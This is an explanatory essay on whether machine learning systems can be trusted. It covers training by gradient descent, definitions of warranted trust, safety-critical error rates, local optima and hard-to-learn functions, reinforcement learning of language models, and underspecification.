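# Whether machine learning systems can be trusted: local peaks, biased or incomplete training data, and unusual situations

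## What a learning system is and what it means to trust one

In machine learning, a computer works out a program's behaviour from examples, instead of a programmer writing it as rules. Developers use it when nobody knows how to write the rules, as in recognising a pedestrian in a camera image, transcribing speech or continuing a sentence. Learned components now help to read X-rays, steer cars and fly drones, and people who build safety equipment have objected to some of these uses. David Parnas (2018), a software engineer, complained in a talk of "a lack of engineering discipline in AI work". The New Lines Institute (2026), a policy institute in Washington, argued that the productive effect of machine learning will stay sharply limited because engineers find it difficult or impossible to build it into applications where a failure harms people. Judging such objections requires some knowledge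 of what training does to a model and a definition of trust precise enough to check.

### How training works

A learned model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers using training examples, each usually an input paired with the right answer. It also needs a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the model is on those examples.

Suppose a delivery firm wants to predict how many minutes a trip will take from its length in kilometres. It chooses the model "minutes = w × kilometres", which has one parameter, w. It has records of two trips: 1 km took 2 minutes, and 2 km took 3 minutes. For the loss it takes the average of the squared errors:

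L(w) = ½ [(w − 2)² + (2w − 3)²]

Training can start at any value of w. Suppose it starts at w = 0, where the model predicts zero minutes for both trips and the loss is 6.5. The slope of the loss at any point is 5w − 8, so at the start it is −8, which means that raising w will lower the loss. The training program raises w by a tenth of the slope's size, to 0.8, and the loss falls to 1.7. The slope there is −4, so the next step is half as long and ends at 1.2, with a loss of 0.5. The step after that ends at 1.4, with a loss of 0.2. The steps keep shrinking as w approaches 1.6, where the slope is zero and the loss is 0.1. No other value of w gives a lower loss, and the loss cannot reach zero because no single value of w fits both trips exactly.

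A deep neural network, the kind of model behind most recent systems, has far more parameters but learns by the same sort of small corrective step. According to the US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), training modifies millions or billions of parameters to reduce the loss, and rarely finds a setting that brings it to zero. Search by small local improvements is called hill climbing, whether it raises a score or lowers a loss. The training examples don't need answers supplied by a person. A language model learns by predicting the next word of existing text, so the text already contains the answers. In reinforcement learning, a system acts by trial and error, and training raises the total reward it collects.

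### The held-out test

A low loss on the recorded trips is weak evidence that the model will predict tomorrow's trips well. A model with enough parameters could store every recorded answer and be useless on anything new. The firm wants generalisation, which means good performance on examples that were not in the training data. The usual way to measure this is to keep some examples out of training and test the finished model on them. If the firm had kept back a third trip, of 3 km in 4 minutes, the trained model would have predicted 4.8 minutes, giving a squared error of 0.64, more than six times the training loss.

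A single trip is weak evidence of the model's accuracy. The average error over a thousand held-out trips is a good estimate of the average error on future trips, if the future trips come from the same source as the held-out ones. Statisticians express this condition by assuming that the training examples, test examples and future cases are all drawn from one fixed probability distribution. The condition roughly holds while the firm keeps making short trips in the same town. If the firm then takes on a 30 km motorway run, the model will predict 48 minutes, and no number of held-out town trips can show whether that prediction is accurate. Such a mismatch between the training data and later use is called a distribution shift.

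There are theoretical bounds on a model's loss on new inputs, but the National Academies committee says they rest on assumptions that don't hold in practice.

### What there is to check against

In conventional engineering, the specification comes first. For a railway crossing barrier, an engineer might write "the barrier shall be down whenever a train is within 1,000 metres" before anyone writes the controller's code. A programmer then implements that requirement, and a reviewer can check the code against it line by line. Hand-written programs still contain plenty of errors, but an error in such a program is a departure from the written specification, and a person who finds it can point to both the faulty code and the requirement it violates.

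For a learned component, the National Academies committee explains, a set of training examples replaces the written functional specification. That set is always incomplete, because nobody can collect an example for every combination of inputs. Designers have to assume a kind of smoothness between the examples, meaning that an input between two examples should get a response between their two answers. Writing a proper specification afterwards is also hard, because nobody knows how to state, in terms of the brightness of individual pixels, that an image contains a car. Reading the finished model does not help much, since its behaviour is spread across millions of numbers that no engineer chose. The standards for safety equipment reflect this difficulty, as many do not address machine learning directly and some forbid certain applications of it.

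Engineers divide the checking of a system into two jobs. Verification asks whether the system meets its specification; validation asks whether the specification was the right one for the purpose. The crossing shows how a system can pass one and fail the other. A train at 180 kilometres an hour covers 1,000 metres in 20 seconds. If a slow lorry needs 30 seconds to clear the tracks, a barrier controller that obeys its specification perfectly will still get someone killed. Verification finds no fault in it, and validation should. With a learned component the two jobs are harder to keep apart, because the same kind of thing, a collection of examples, serves both as the statement of what the component should do and as the yardstick for whether it does it. A high score on held-out examples is a verification result of a sort. Whether those examples represent the task is a question for validation,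 and the score cannot answer it. (Machine learning has its own, unrelated use of the word: a "validation set" is a batch of examples on which developers compare candidate models before choosing one.)

### Trust, reliance and warranted trust

To trust a learned system is to trust it to do a particular task, in a particular environment, at a tolerable failure rate. Nobody can tell whether the system deserves that trust without knowing the user, the task, the environment, and the failure rate.

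Whether a system can be trusted can change with the system, the task or the environment. The National Academies committee describes a racing drone that beat the Swiss champion by half a second, using a controller trained by reinforcement learning. After a small change to the racetrack, human champions easily outflew it, although the system and the task were the same. The psychologist Robert Hoffman gave a more everyday example. He was sure that his word processor would handle simple documents, and equally sure that it would crash on a long one full of high-resolution images.

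*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) quotes Hoffman's example and builds a definition of trust that accommodates it. The paper uses the word "contract" for what a person trusts a model to do, and holds that a contract must be explicit and include the context of use. Under this definition, a person trusts a model to a contract when they believe the model can fulfill it and they accept vulnerability to what the model does. A loan officer who acts on a credit score is vulnerable in this sense, because they stand to lose money if the applicant defaults. Trust isn't involved when someone who already knows the answer consults the model out of curiosity, because they risk nothing.

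Trust in this sense is a state of mind, and it differs from reliance, which is something people do. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people work with automatic equipment, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of using the equipment and letting its output stand. Trust influences reliance without fixing it. An operator may trust an automatic controller and have no time to switch it on; a clerk whose employer insists on a scoring tool relies on it whatever she thinks of it. (Jacovi and Miller keep the word "reliance" for something else, the confidence people have in objects such as stools, to which nobody attributes intentions.)

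Lee and See call trust calibrated when its level matches what the automation can do. Trust above that level leads to misuse. In their examples, pilots failed to take manual control as the autopilot crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a malfunctioning navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Trust below that level leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. A generally suspicious temperament does not seem to prevent misuse. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4 percent of its failures, while those who scored lower detected 18.7 percent.

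Calibration measures whether people's trust in a model matches its trustworthiness, but not why the two match. Jacovi and Miller add that trust is warranted only when the model's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, they propose measuring how much people trust the model, secretly making the model better or worse, and then measuring trust again. If trust doesn't change, it was based on something other than the model's ability, perhaps an attractive interface. A large budget often pays for both a good interface and a good model, so a user who judges by the interface will often be right, but her trust is still unwarranted. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* sometimes treats "calibrated" and "warranted" as near synonyms, but this example shows why they should be kept distinct. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) does distinguish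 them, because trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

In practice, a system's trustworthiness can affect a user's trust only through evidence. Trust is therefore warranted when it rests on evidence that the system will do what the user relies on it to do. When the user cannot follow a model's reasoning, that evidence is mostly the model's record on test cases. According to Jacovi and Miller, the record counts as evidence only if the test data are accurate and representative, the process that generates cases does not drift much, and the measure of success represents the contract, so that only a model able to keep the contract could pass.

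Evidence of this kind yields a probability. *Trust in AI* (2022), which also works with contracts, defines a trustworthiness score as the subjective likelihood that a model will succeed on a stated contract, given the available evidence about its behaviour. It leaves the decision about how much human involvement to keep to a further analysis of risks and consequences, so the same score can be high enough for one use and far too low for another.

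### How rare failure has to be

Safety engineers define risk by how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, and they call a system safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates. That level depends on context. The National Academies committee observes that the tolerable risk for the same aircraft differs between commercial and military use, and that the Wright brothers accepted dangers no airline passenger would. Industrial standards grade equipment accordingly, from level 1, which might suit the traffic lights at an intersection, to level 4, for an airliner's flight controls.

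According to Frueh (2025), in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, George Pappas, the engineer who chaired the committee, said that people in machine learning may be happy with a performance of 95 or 97 percent, while engineers working on safety-critical systems would like errors of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. An accuracy of 95 percent means one error in 20 cases, and 97 percent means about one in 33, so the error rates differ by a factor of 30 to 50 million. If a system processes ten camera images a second, 95 percent accuracy means an error every two seconds on average, while an error rate of one in a billion means one about every three years.

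The comparison is rough because a benchmark counts wrong answers per image, whereas safety engineers usually count dangerous failures per hour of operation or per demand on the system, after accounting for any backups. One misread image need not cause a collision if the next is read correctly or if a radar also detects the obstacle. The gap is still enormous, and the committee calls it essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone. It wants designers to assume that a learned component will often be wrong and to build the rest of the system accordingly. This demand is practical, given what conventional engineering has achieved. In 2022 the fatality risk of commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights, which means a person flying every day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

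Frueh also quotes Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the committee, as saying that work in machine learning has generally focused on average-case accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case. Two models can both be right 97 percent of the time even if one spreads its mistakes evenly and the other makes nearly all of them on people in wheelchairs.

### The argument against trust

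The case against trusting learned systems is an argument with four premises:

1. Training is a local search, with no general guarantee of finding the best solution.
2. The best-scoring solution reflects the score and the data, and either may mislead.
3. Training does not settle how the model behaves in situations unlike the data.
4. No available check closes these gaps.

Therefore, reliance on a learned system is unwarranted without further evidence.

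The delivery firm's model illustrates each premise. Its loss had a single lowest point, so small steps from any start led to w = 1.6, but according to premise 1, one cannot count on this in general. Even a perfect search finds only the w that minimises squared error on the recorded trips. If drivers logged their times carelessly, or if customers mind a late parcel far more than an early one, that w minimises the wrong quantity, which is the worry in premise 2. The motorway run illustrates premise 3, since two short trips in town are compatible with any travel time over 30 kilometres of open road. A sceptic who asserts premise 4 has to hold that neither held-out tests, nor mathematical proof, nor watching the system at work, nor the assurance cases in which engineers assemble such evidence can make up for the gaps left by the search and the data.

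The conclusion is about whether people have good reason to rely on a system, and it does not predict that the system will fail. A model could run for ten years without a serious error even though its users never had good reason to expect that. The amount of evidence they need depends on the failure rate they can tolerate. A few hundred test cases can be enough for a model that predicts parcel delivery times, but they provide almost no evidence that a component fails no more than once in a billion times.

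## Hill climbing and local peaks

Premise 1 of the argument against trust is that training may miss the best solution because it is a local search. The delivery firm's model was too simple to have this problem, but a search over eight positions is enough to show it.

### Peaks, plateaus and saddles

Suppose the positions are in a row, with heights 1, 3, 5, 4, 2, 6, 9 and 7. A search for the highest position can examine only the positions next to its current one. Steepest hill climbing moves to the highest neighbour if it is higher than the current position, and otherwise stops. From the first position, it moves from height 1 to 3 to 5. The neighbours there have heights 3 and 4, so it stops, four places away from the 9.

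The 5 is a local optimum, or local peak, because it is higher than its neighbours but lower than a position further away. The 9 is the global optimum, the highest position. The search cannot distinguish the two because it compares a position only with its neighbours, which are lower in both cases.

Where the search ends depends on where it starts. The first four positions lead to the 5 and the last four to the 9, so a random start succeeds half the time. A simple remedy is to restart the search from ten random positions and keep the best result. The chance that all ten runs miss the 9 is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Restarts work this well only because half the positions lead to the top. If only one position in a million did, ten runs would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, and an even chance would take about 693,000 runs.

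A search can also stop on a plateau or at a saddle point, though neither is a peak. On a plateau, neighbouring positions have equal heights. If the first three positions all had height 3, a search that began at the first would find no higher neighbour and stay there. A saddle point needs at least two dimensions and is usually pictured as a mountain pass. The ground rises towards the summits on either side and falls towards the valleys in front and behind, but the slope is zero at the pass itself.

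### The same search in millions of dimensions

Gradient descent, the method that trained the delivery firm's model, is a form of hill climbing that minimises loss instead of maximising height, so it can get stuck at a local minimum instead of a local peak. A model with a million parameters has too many neighbouring settings to try one by one, so the training program calculates the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter, then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction in which the loss falls fastest.

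*The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the mathematics, uses a model with two parameters to show what this terrain can look like. The model multiplies its input by w and the result by v. For the input 1, the right answer is also 1, so the loss is (vw − 1)². The loss is zero whenever the product of v and w is 1, for instance when both are 1, or when one is 10 and the other is 0.1.

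At v = w = 0 the loss is 1 and both slopes are zero, so gradient descent that starts exactly there never moves. This is a saddle point, not a local minimum, because raising both numbers to 0.1 lowers the loss to about 0.98, while raising one and lowering the other by the same amount increases it to about 1.02. It is the only point where gradient descent can stop with a loss above zero.

This saddle is easy to leave. From v = w = 0.001, with each step a tenth of the slope, both numbers grow by about 20 percent a step and are close to 0.9 after about 40 steps. Starting a thousand times closer to the saddle adds only 38 steps.

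### What mathematicians have proved

The two-parameter model is a tiny linear network, one whose layers only multiply by weights and add. In *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* (1989), Baldi and Hornik proved that linear networks with one hidden layer, a layer between input and output, have no bad local minima. They conjectured the same for deeper ones, and Kawaguchi proved it in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016). In a deep linear network, every local minimum is a global minimum, and every other point where the slope is zero is a saddle. Baldi had already warned in the 1980s that these landscapes contain many saddles, and that the lower the loss at a saddle, the fewer directions lead out of it.

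These theorems have limited relevance to the networks people use. A linear network can compute only what a single layer could, no matter how many layers it has. So practical networks put a nonlinear operation between the layers, most often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, showed that this small change is enough to bring back bad local minima. They generated the right answers with a target network of the same form and size as the one being trained, so a perfect solution existed. Even in this favourable setting, they proved with computer assistance that bad local minima can exist for networks of 6 to 20 neurons (the units that make up a layer). When the inputs have many dimensions, nearly every target network of these sizes produces them.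 In their experiments, training had a high chance of ending in a bad local minimum, and the chance rose with the size of the network. Giving the trained network slightly more neurons than the target network appeared to remove most of these minima.

Width also helps in theory, but only under certain conditions. Sun and colleagues define a bad basin as a region that is surrounded by higher ground and contains no global minimum. They report a theorem that rules out bad basins when the last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are training examples. The theorem also requires that the examples differ from one another, that each neuron's output changes without jumps, and that the loss for each example is a bowl-shaped function of the network's output. Bad local minima can still exist, but only on flat stretches that are not at the bottom of a basin. With one neuron fewer than the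 number of examples, the guarantee fails, because a bad minimum with higher ground on all sides can exist for some data and some types of neuron.

Researchers once accepted a stronger claim, that wide networks with one hidden layer have no bad local minima. The proof showed only that a tiny nudge from any point can reach the start of a descending path to a global minimum. But a point on a flat stretch can be a bad local minimum even if a nudge along the stretch reaches such a path. Sun and colleagues describe a counterexample that shows the claim is false.

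For a million training examples, the width theorem requires a million neurons in the last hidden layer. If the layer before it had a thousand, the connections between the two would need a billion parameters. A network this wide also has enough weights in its final layer to memorise the training answers instead of generalising.

In practice, much less width is enough to help. Sun and colleagues reproduce an experiment on an image classifier with 56 layers, in which doubling the width cut the test error from 13.31 to 10.26 percent. At eight times the original width, the error was 8.70 percent, but widening every layer that much multiplies the number of connections between layers by about 64.

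### Hard to learn without a bad minimum

Hill climbing can fail even on a landscape without bad minima. The standard example is parity. The parity of three bits, each 0 or 1, is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model has learned to use the first two bits but ignores the third. For each setting of the first two, the third bit is 0 in half the cases and 1 in the other half, and changing it flips the right answer. Any rule that uses only the first two bits is therefore right on exactly four of the eight inputs, no better than guessing. The model minimizes its squared error by answering ½ every time. Counting the ones is much easier, because each bit the model takes into account brings it closer to the answer.

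| Bits the model uses | Lowest average squared error, parity | Lowest average squared error, counting the ones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| One | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Two | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

In the parity column, the error stays the same until the model uses every relevant bit, so a search that follows small improvements gets no guidance. Any subset of the n bits could be the relevant one, which gives 2ⁿ possibilities, more than a quadrillion when n is 50. The computer scientist Michael Kearns proved that no method that learns only from averages over the data can learn all parities in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of n. Gradient descent is such a method because it follows the slope of the loss, which is an average over the examples.

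The difficulty comes from how gradient descent searches, since the data contain enough information to find the rule. Someone who knew the rule was a parity could find the relevant bits by solving linear equations, using little more than n examples.

Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) show in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* that bad local minima cannot fully explain why gradient descent fails on parity. They study tree tensor networks, in which small units form a tree. Each unit multiplies together the outputs of the units below it and adds up the products with adjustable weights. These networks can represent any logical formula in which each input appears once, including parity.

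Their main theorem concerns minimum-norm settings, which have the smallest sum of squared parameters among all settings that compute the same function. In the two-parameter model, v = w = 1 is minimum-norm, with a sum of 2, while 10 and 0.1 give the same product but a sum of about 100. Furman and colleagues prove that if the network can represent the target exactly, any local minimum that is also minimum-norm is a global minimum. They also prove that from any imperfect setting, minimum-norm or not, some path reaches a lower loss without the loss ever rising. The minimum-norm condition is less restrictive than it sounds, because idealised gradient descent that starts at a minimum-norm setting stays among such settings.

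All of this holds for parity, which is still hard to learn. Furman and colleagues suggest that extremely flat saddles are the cause. They examine a network with every weight set to ½, which outputs ½ for every input. The network can improve from there only if every unit in the bottom row of the tree starts to distinguish its inputs, so the improvement is a product of many small numbers.

Near the saddle of the two-parameter model, moving a distance d lowers the loss in proportion to d², so halving the distance quarters the reduction. For the parity of 32 bits, Furman and colleagues prove that the reduction near the saddle is at most a constant times d¹⁷, so halving the distance divides this limit by 131,072. A path downhill exists, but its slope is so slight that a search could take impractically long to follow it.

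They prove that the flat saddles exist but only propose that these saddles cause the hardness. Their theorem also depends on its conditions, and bad minima can return when they relax them. A worst-case result does not mean that ordinary tasks are like parity. Neural networks learn to recognise faces and translate sentences, so those tasks must offer some partial credit.

The usual remedies for a stuck search do little to help with parity. Most training programs estimate the slope from a small random batch of examples, and the noise in that estimate can push a search off an ordinary saddle. But the known guarantees of a quick escape cover only saddles where some direction curves clearly downwards, as in the two-parameter model. Noise also keeps the search from settling, so developers usually shrink the steps towards the end and wait longer. Restarting means repeating the entire training run,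 and on a hard parity the new run is likely to start somewhere just as flat.

### Learning only from what the system tries

In supervised training, every example comes with the right answer, so a small movement towards it can reduce the loss. Reinforcement learning scores only what the system tries, so a good solution it never tries has no influence on training.

The score can also lead a system away from its goal. For example, a robot in a maze might be two metres from the exit, but with a wall in the way and the only route starting with twenty metres in the opposite direction. If the score is closeness to the exit, the robot does best by standing against the wall, and the first twenty metres of the route lower its score. Lehman and Stanley (2011) call this deception in *Abandoning Objectives*, and their maze experiments are the classic demonstration.

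Lehman and Stanley used evolutionary search, which repeatedly keeps and varies the best of many candidate controllers. One version scored the candidates on progress towards the goal. The other, novelty search, ignored the goal and rewarded controllers for behaving differently from earlier ones. Novelty search did significantly better, both in the maze and in a second task, making a simulated two-legged robot walk. A related chapter, *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, draws the general lesson that the more ambitious the objective, the less information its slope gives about how to reach it.

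Novelty search replaces one design problem with another, since somebody has to define what counts as different behaviour. For a robot in a maze, its position on the floor is a good measure. Difference in wording is a poor measure for a system that writes mathematical proofs, because the system could produce endless new texts that prove nothing.

Language models now learn much of their mathematics and programming by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several attempts at a problem, and the program gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. A widely used method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each reward with the rest of its group:

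A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

An attempt becomes more probable if its A is positive and less probable if its A is negative. If one attempt in eight is right, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the right attempt gets an A of +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and every A is zero. (In practice the formula adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) The rewards then change no parameters, so the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a zero-advantage group. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will produce such a group 99.2 percent of the time, so it learns almost nothing from the problems it has most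 to learn from.

### Does the training reach anything new?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares base models with the same models after reinforcement learning, to test whether the training takes them beyond what they could already do. It uses a measure called pass@k, the percentage of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@256 approximates how many of the problems the model can solve at all.

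In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 competition-level mathematics problems, with eight attempts per problem. They kept 821 similar problems out of training.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, held-out problems | Pass@256, held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
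| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Accuracy on a single attempt nearly tripled on the held-out problems, but the model lost the ability to solve about 43 of the 821, even with 256 attempts at each. Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in models of up to 32 billion parameters and in programming and visual tasks. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

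Lucky guesses could explain part of the base models' success. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and some of these experiments allowed 1,024 attempts. That many blind guesses would include the right answer about 64 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems and found at least one sound solution in most cases. The programming results are stronger evidence because a guess hardly ever passes a full set of tests.

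Another comparison suggests that the search, not the model's size, was the limiting factor. Yue and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained on worked solutions from a stronger model, and it did better than its base model at every number of attempts. Better parameter settings therefore existed, but reinforcement learning had not found them. Yue and colleagues think the base model's tendencies confine the search, because an attempt that strays far from them is usually nonsense and gets no reward. They contrast this with the game of Go, where systems that started from scratch discovered new strategies. They left open whether much longer training would change the result. Raising the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32 slightly widened the trained model's range, but the base model still overtook it.

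How much the narrowing matters depends on how the model is used. Someone who asks once and acts on the answer is much better off with the trained model, but a mathematician who can generate hundreds of attempts and check each one automatically may prefer the base model.

Cai and colleagues claim that a suitable curriculum, meaning a planned choice of training problems, can extend the range. The model first makes three sets of 256 attempts at each training problem to identify problems near the edge of its ability. A stronger model then writes worked solutions for 20 of these problems, and the original model learns from them before ordinary GRPO resumes. The whole cycle runs three times.

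Across five models and three sets of mathematics problems, the curriculum raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while plain reinforcement learning lowered it by an average of 0.5. The effect of plain reinforcement learning varied widely between models. In the scores that Cai and colleagues report, it raised pass@256 by about 14 points for Qwen3-8B and lowered it by about 15 for LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues found therefore appears to be common but not inevitable.

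The curriculum result does not show that reinforcement learning can escape a local peak by itself. The new ideas came at least partly from the worked solutions, and finding the right problems took 768 attempts per problem in every cycle. The reported scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also imply that the base model left 53 test problems unsolved, but the paper's separate count is 86. The gain in pass@256 is large enough to take seriously, but the problem-by-problem figures need checking.

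### Strategy collapse

Long training can narrow a model's range and, worse, reduce its accuracy. *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) describes runs in which accuracy rises for a time and then drops abruptly. The drops occurred in two model families and with five training recipes, including two that penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point.

Their explanation is that training concentrates on a single strategy. Suppose a model has two ways of solving geometry problems, and method A works slightly more often than method B. Training makes A more common, so B gets fewer chances to earn a reward and becomes rarer still. Once only one attempt in a thousand uses B, eight attempts at a problem that only B can solve will nearly always all fail, and GRPO has no way to bring B back.

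Huang and colleagues support this account with two theorems. They prove that, under assumptions about step size and answer length, training will with high probability put nearly all the probability on one strategy. They also prove that a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to reach a given accuracy. For 500 test problems with varied answers, this minimum is roughly twelve times as large at 80 percent accuracy as at 40 percent. If training keeps reducing the number of strategies, the model eventually has too few to sustain its accuracy. The minimum is known only up to a constant factor, so the theorem does not predict when accuracy will drop.

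They propose a warning signal for that purpose, which compares the directions in which a group's attempts push the model's outputs. The signal is about 1 when the attempts are unrelated and rises as they become more alike. In their experiments, it crossed an alarm threshold of 1.013 before accuracy fell. They report one exception, a science test with four answer choices. The second theorem does not apply there because it assumes that different problems have different answers, so concentrating on one strategy does not necessarily ruin the score.

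Their remedy is to have another language model suggest four different methods for each training problem, and to hold back any method whose use is growing faster than the others. On the 2026 AIME, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B to 56.7 percent, from 43.3 percent with the best of the older training techniques. That is 16 more correct answers in 120 attempts, since the competition has 30 problems and the model tried each four times. Adding the suggested methods to plain GRPO without the balancing left accuracy at 43.3 percent, which supports the claim that preserving variety caused the improvement. The suggestions require a second capable model, and someone has to decide how many methods to preserve.

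### How often local peaks are to blame

Researchers have long worried about local peaks. In the expanded edition of *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert complained that other researchers spoke "as though becoming trapped on local maxima were rarely a serious problem". For large supervised networks, those researchers turned out to be mostly right. Sun and colleagues note that training can often find the global minimum of a well-chosen loss. This is compatible with the National Academies committee's remark that training rarely brings the loss to exactly zero, because a tiny remaining loss leaves little to gain. For example, if the loss cannot go below zero and training brings it down to 0.001, no other setting of the network's weights can lower it by more than 0.001.

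If a supervised search does get stuck, developers can usually tell because the loss is too high. They can then run the training again with a wider network or a different starting point. Trust also doesn't require the best possible solution. If the task needs a height of 4, a search that stops at a peak of height 5 is good enough.

The objection is weaker when nobody knows how low the loss could go. A language model that predicts the next word can never reach zero loss, because many sentences have several reasonable continuations. A high loss might mean that the search stopped early, or that the text is unpredictable.

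Premise 1 matters mainly in reinforcement learning. If a model solves 28 percent of its test problems on the first attempt, we can't tell from that score what a better search would have found. The score can also keep rising during training while the range of problems the model can solve shrinks. Anyone who relies on such a model for more than its measured average needs separate evidence about the problems it may have lost the ability to solve.

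For supervised networks, successful searches raise more serious doubts than searches that get stuck on local peaks. A network can bring its training loss close to zero with a rule that works on the training examples for a reason unrelated to the task, and a better search would not expose this flaw.

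## When the best score belongs to the wrong rule

A two-parameter model is enough to show how a successful search can return the wrong rule, which is part of the worry in premise 2.

### Two rules with the same score

Suppose the delivery firm wants a model that flags fragile parcels. Its records hold two facts about each parcel, whether it contains glass and whether the box is red, and the firm codes each as 1 for yes and 0 for no. So far, one glassware shop has sent all the glass, and nobody else uses red boxes. Both facts are therefore 1 for the shop's parcels and 0 for everyone else's. The model computes

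score = a × glass + b × red

and flags a parcel if the score is above ½. The right answer is 1 for the shop's parcels and 0 for the rest. If half the parcels come from the shop, the average squared error is

L = ½ (a + b − 1)²

The loss is zero whenever a and b add up to 1. The model goes by the contents when a = 1 and b = 0, and by the colour of the box when a = 0 and b = 1. Testing on held-out parcels cannot distinguish the two rules, because those parcels come from the same customers. When a second glassware shop signs up and ships in brown boxes, the contents rule flags all of its parcels and the colour rule flags none.

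Which rule the firm gets depends on the starting values of a and b, which training programs usually draw at random. The slope of the loss is a + b − 1 with respect to both parameters, so each training step changes them by the same amount and the difference between them stays constant. A run that starts at a = 0.9 and b = 0 ends at a = 0.95 and b = 0.05, and gives the new shop's parcels a score of 0.95. If the starting values are swapped, the final values are swapped too, and the same parcels get a score of 0.05.

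This is underspecification, in which many different models score equally well on the held-out test, so the score gives no basis for choosing between them. It differs from a local optimum, where the search stops at a higher loss than some other setting would give, because every run here reaches zero loss. It also differs from a wrong objective, where the score does not measure what the firm wants. If clerks had recorded which parcels customers insured instead of which were fragile, the model that best predicts insurance would have the lowest loss. A better search can fix a local optimum, but it cannot show which of several equally scoring models is right, and under a wrong objective it only brings the model closer to the wrong target.

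### What the random seed decides

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022, first circulated in 2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues measured how much chance affects full-sized systems. They use "pipeline" for the full procedure of training and validating a model, and call a pipeline underspecified when it can return many distinct models with equally strong test performance. They ran the same pipelines repeatedly, changing only the random seed (a number that fixes the program's random choices, such as the starting values and the order of the examples) or some similarly minor choice. They then compared the resulting models on the ordinary held-out test and on stress tests, which probe one property at a time, for instance by blurring the images.

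For vision, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy on the ordinary held-out test averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points between copies. On coarsely pixelated photographs, the average was 19.7 percent and the standard deviation 2.4 points, so copies that scored almost the same on the ordinary test often differed by several points. A larger model called BiT, which had first learned from a far bigger collection of images, showed the same pattern. Its copies averaged 86.2 percent on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 46.2 percent on low-contrast images, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

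Ties explain only part of these failures. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 points, and the seed changed the result by only a few, so most of the damage was common to all the copies. On some stress tests, the copies scored nearly the same. BiT, which had higher held-out accuracy than ResNet-50, also did far better on low-contrast images (46.2 percent against 9.1). Held-out accuracy is therefore some guide to how models will do on stress tests when their scores differ, but not when they tie. The spread between seeds is only a lower limit on how much tied models can disagree, because 50 runs of one procedure sample only the rules that procedure tends to find.

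The medical experiments matter more for trust because their stress tests resemble conditions in clinics. D'Amour and colleagues trained copies of a model that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The copies performed similarly overall but varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. Copies of a model that classifies skin conditions also had similar overall accuracy but differed more within particular skin types. A clinic that bought one of these copies could not tell from the overall accuracy whether that copy would work well with the clinic's camera or patients.

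A third medical pipeline predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, from health records. These records include blood test results, which reflect the patient's kidney function, and the time each test was ordered, which reflects the hospital's routines. To imitate a hospital with different routines, the researchers altered the recorded times and removed all but a basic panel of blood tests. These changes affected some models more than others, even among models that had scored similarly on the unaltered records. This suggests that some models relied more on hospital routine than others did.

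Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) conclude in *Predicting is not Understanding* that accuracy on data like the training data cannot identify which model will work well on other kinds of data without further assumptions. As in the parcel example, the score constrains a model's answers only on the kinds of input in the data, so two models can agree on all of those and disagree on everything else. Their example is a set of photographs in which birds nearly always appear in natural surroundings. A model can label these pictures correctly from the bird's shape or from the background, but only the shape works for a bird in a city street. Teney and colleagues reject the advice in some earlier papers to choose models by in-domain accuracy.

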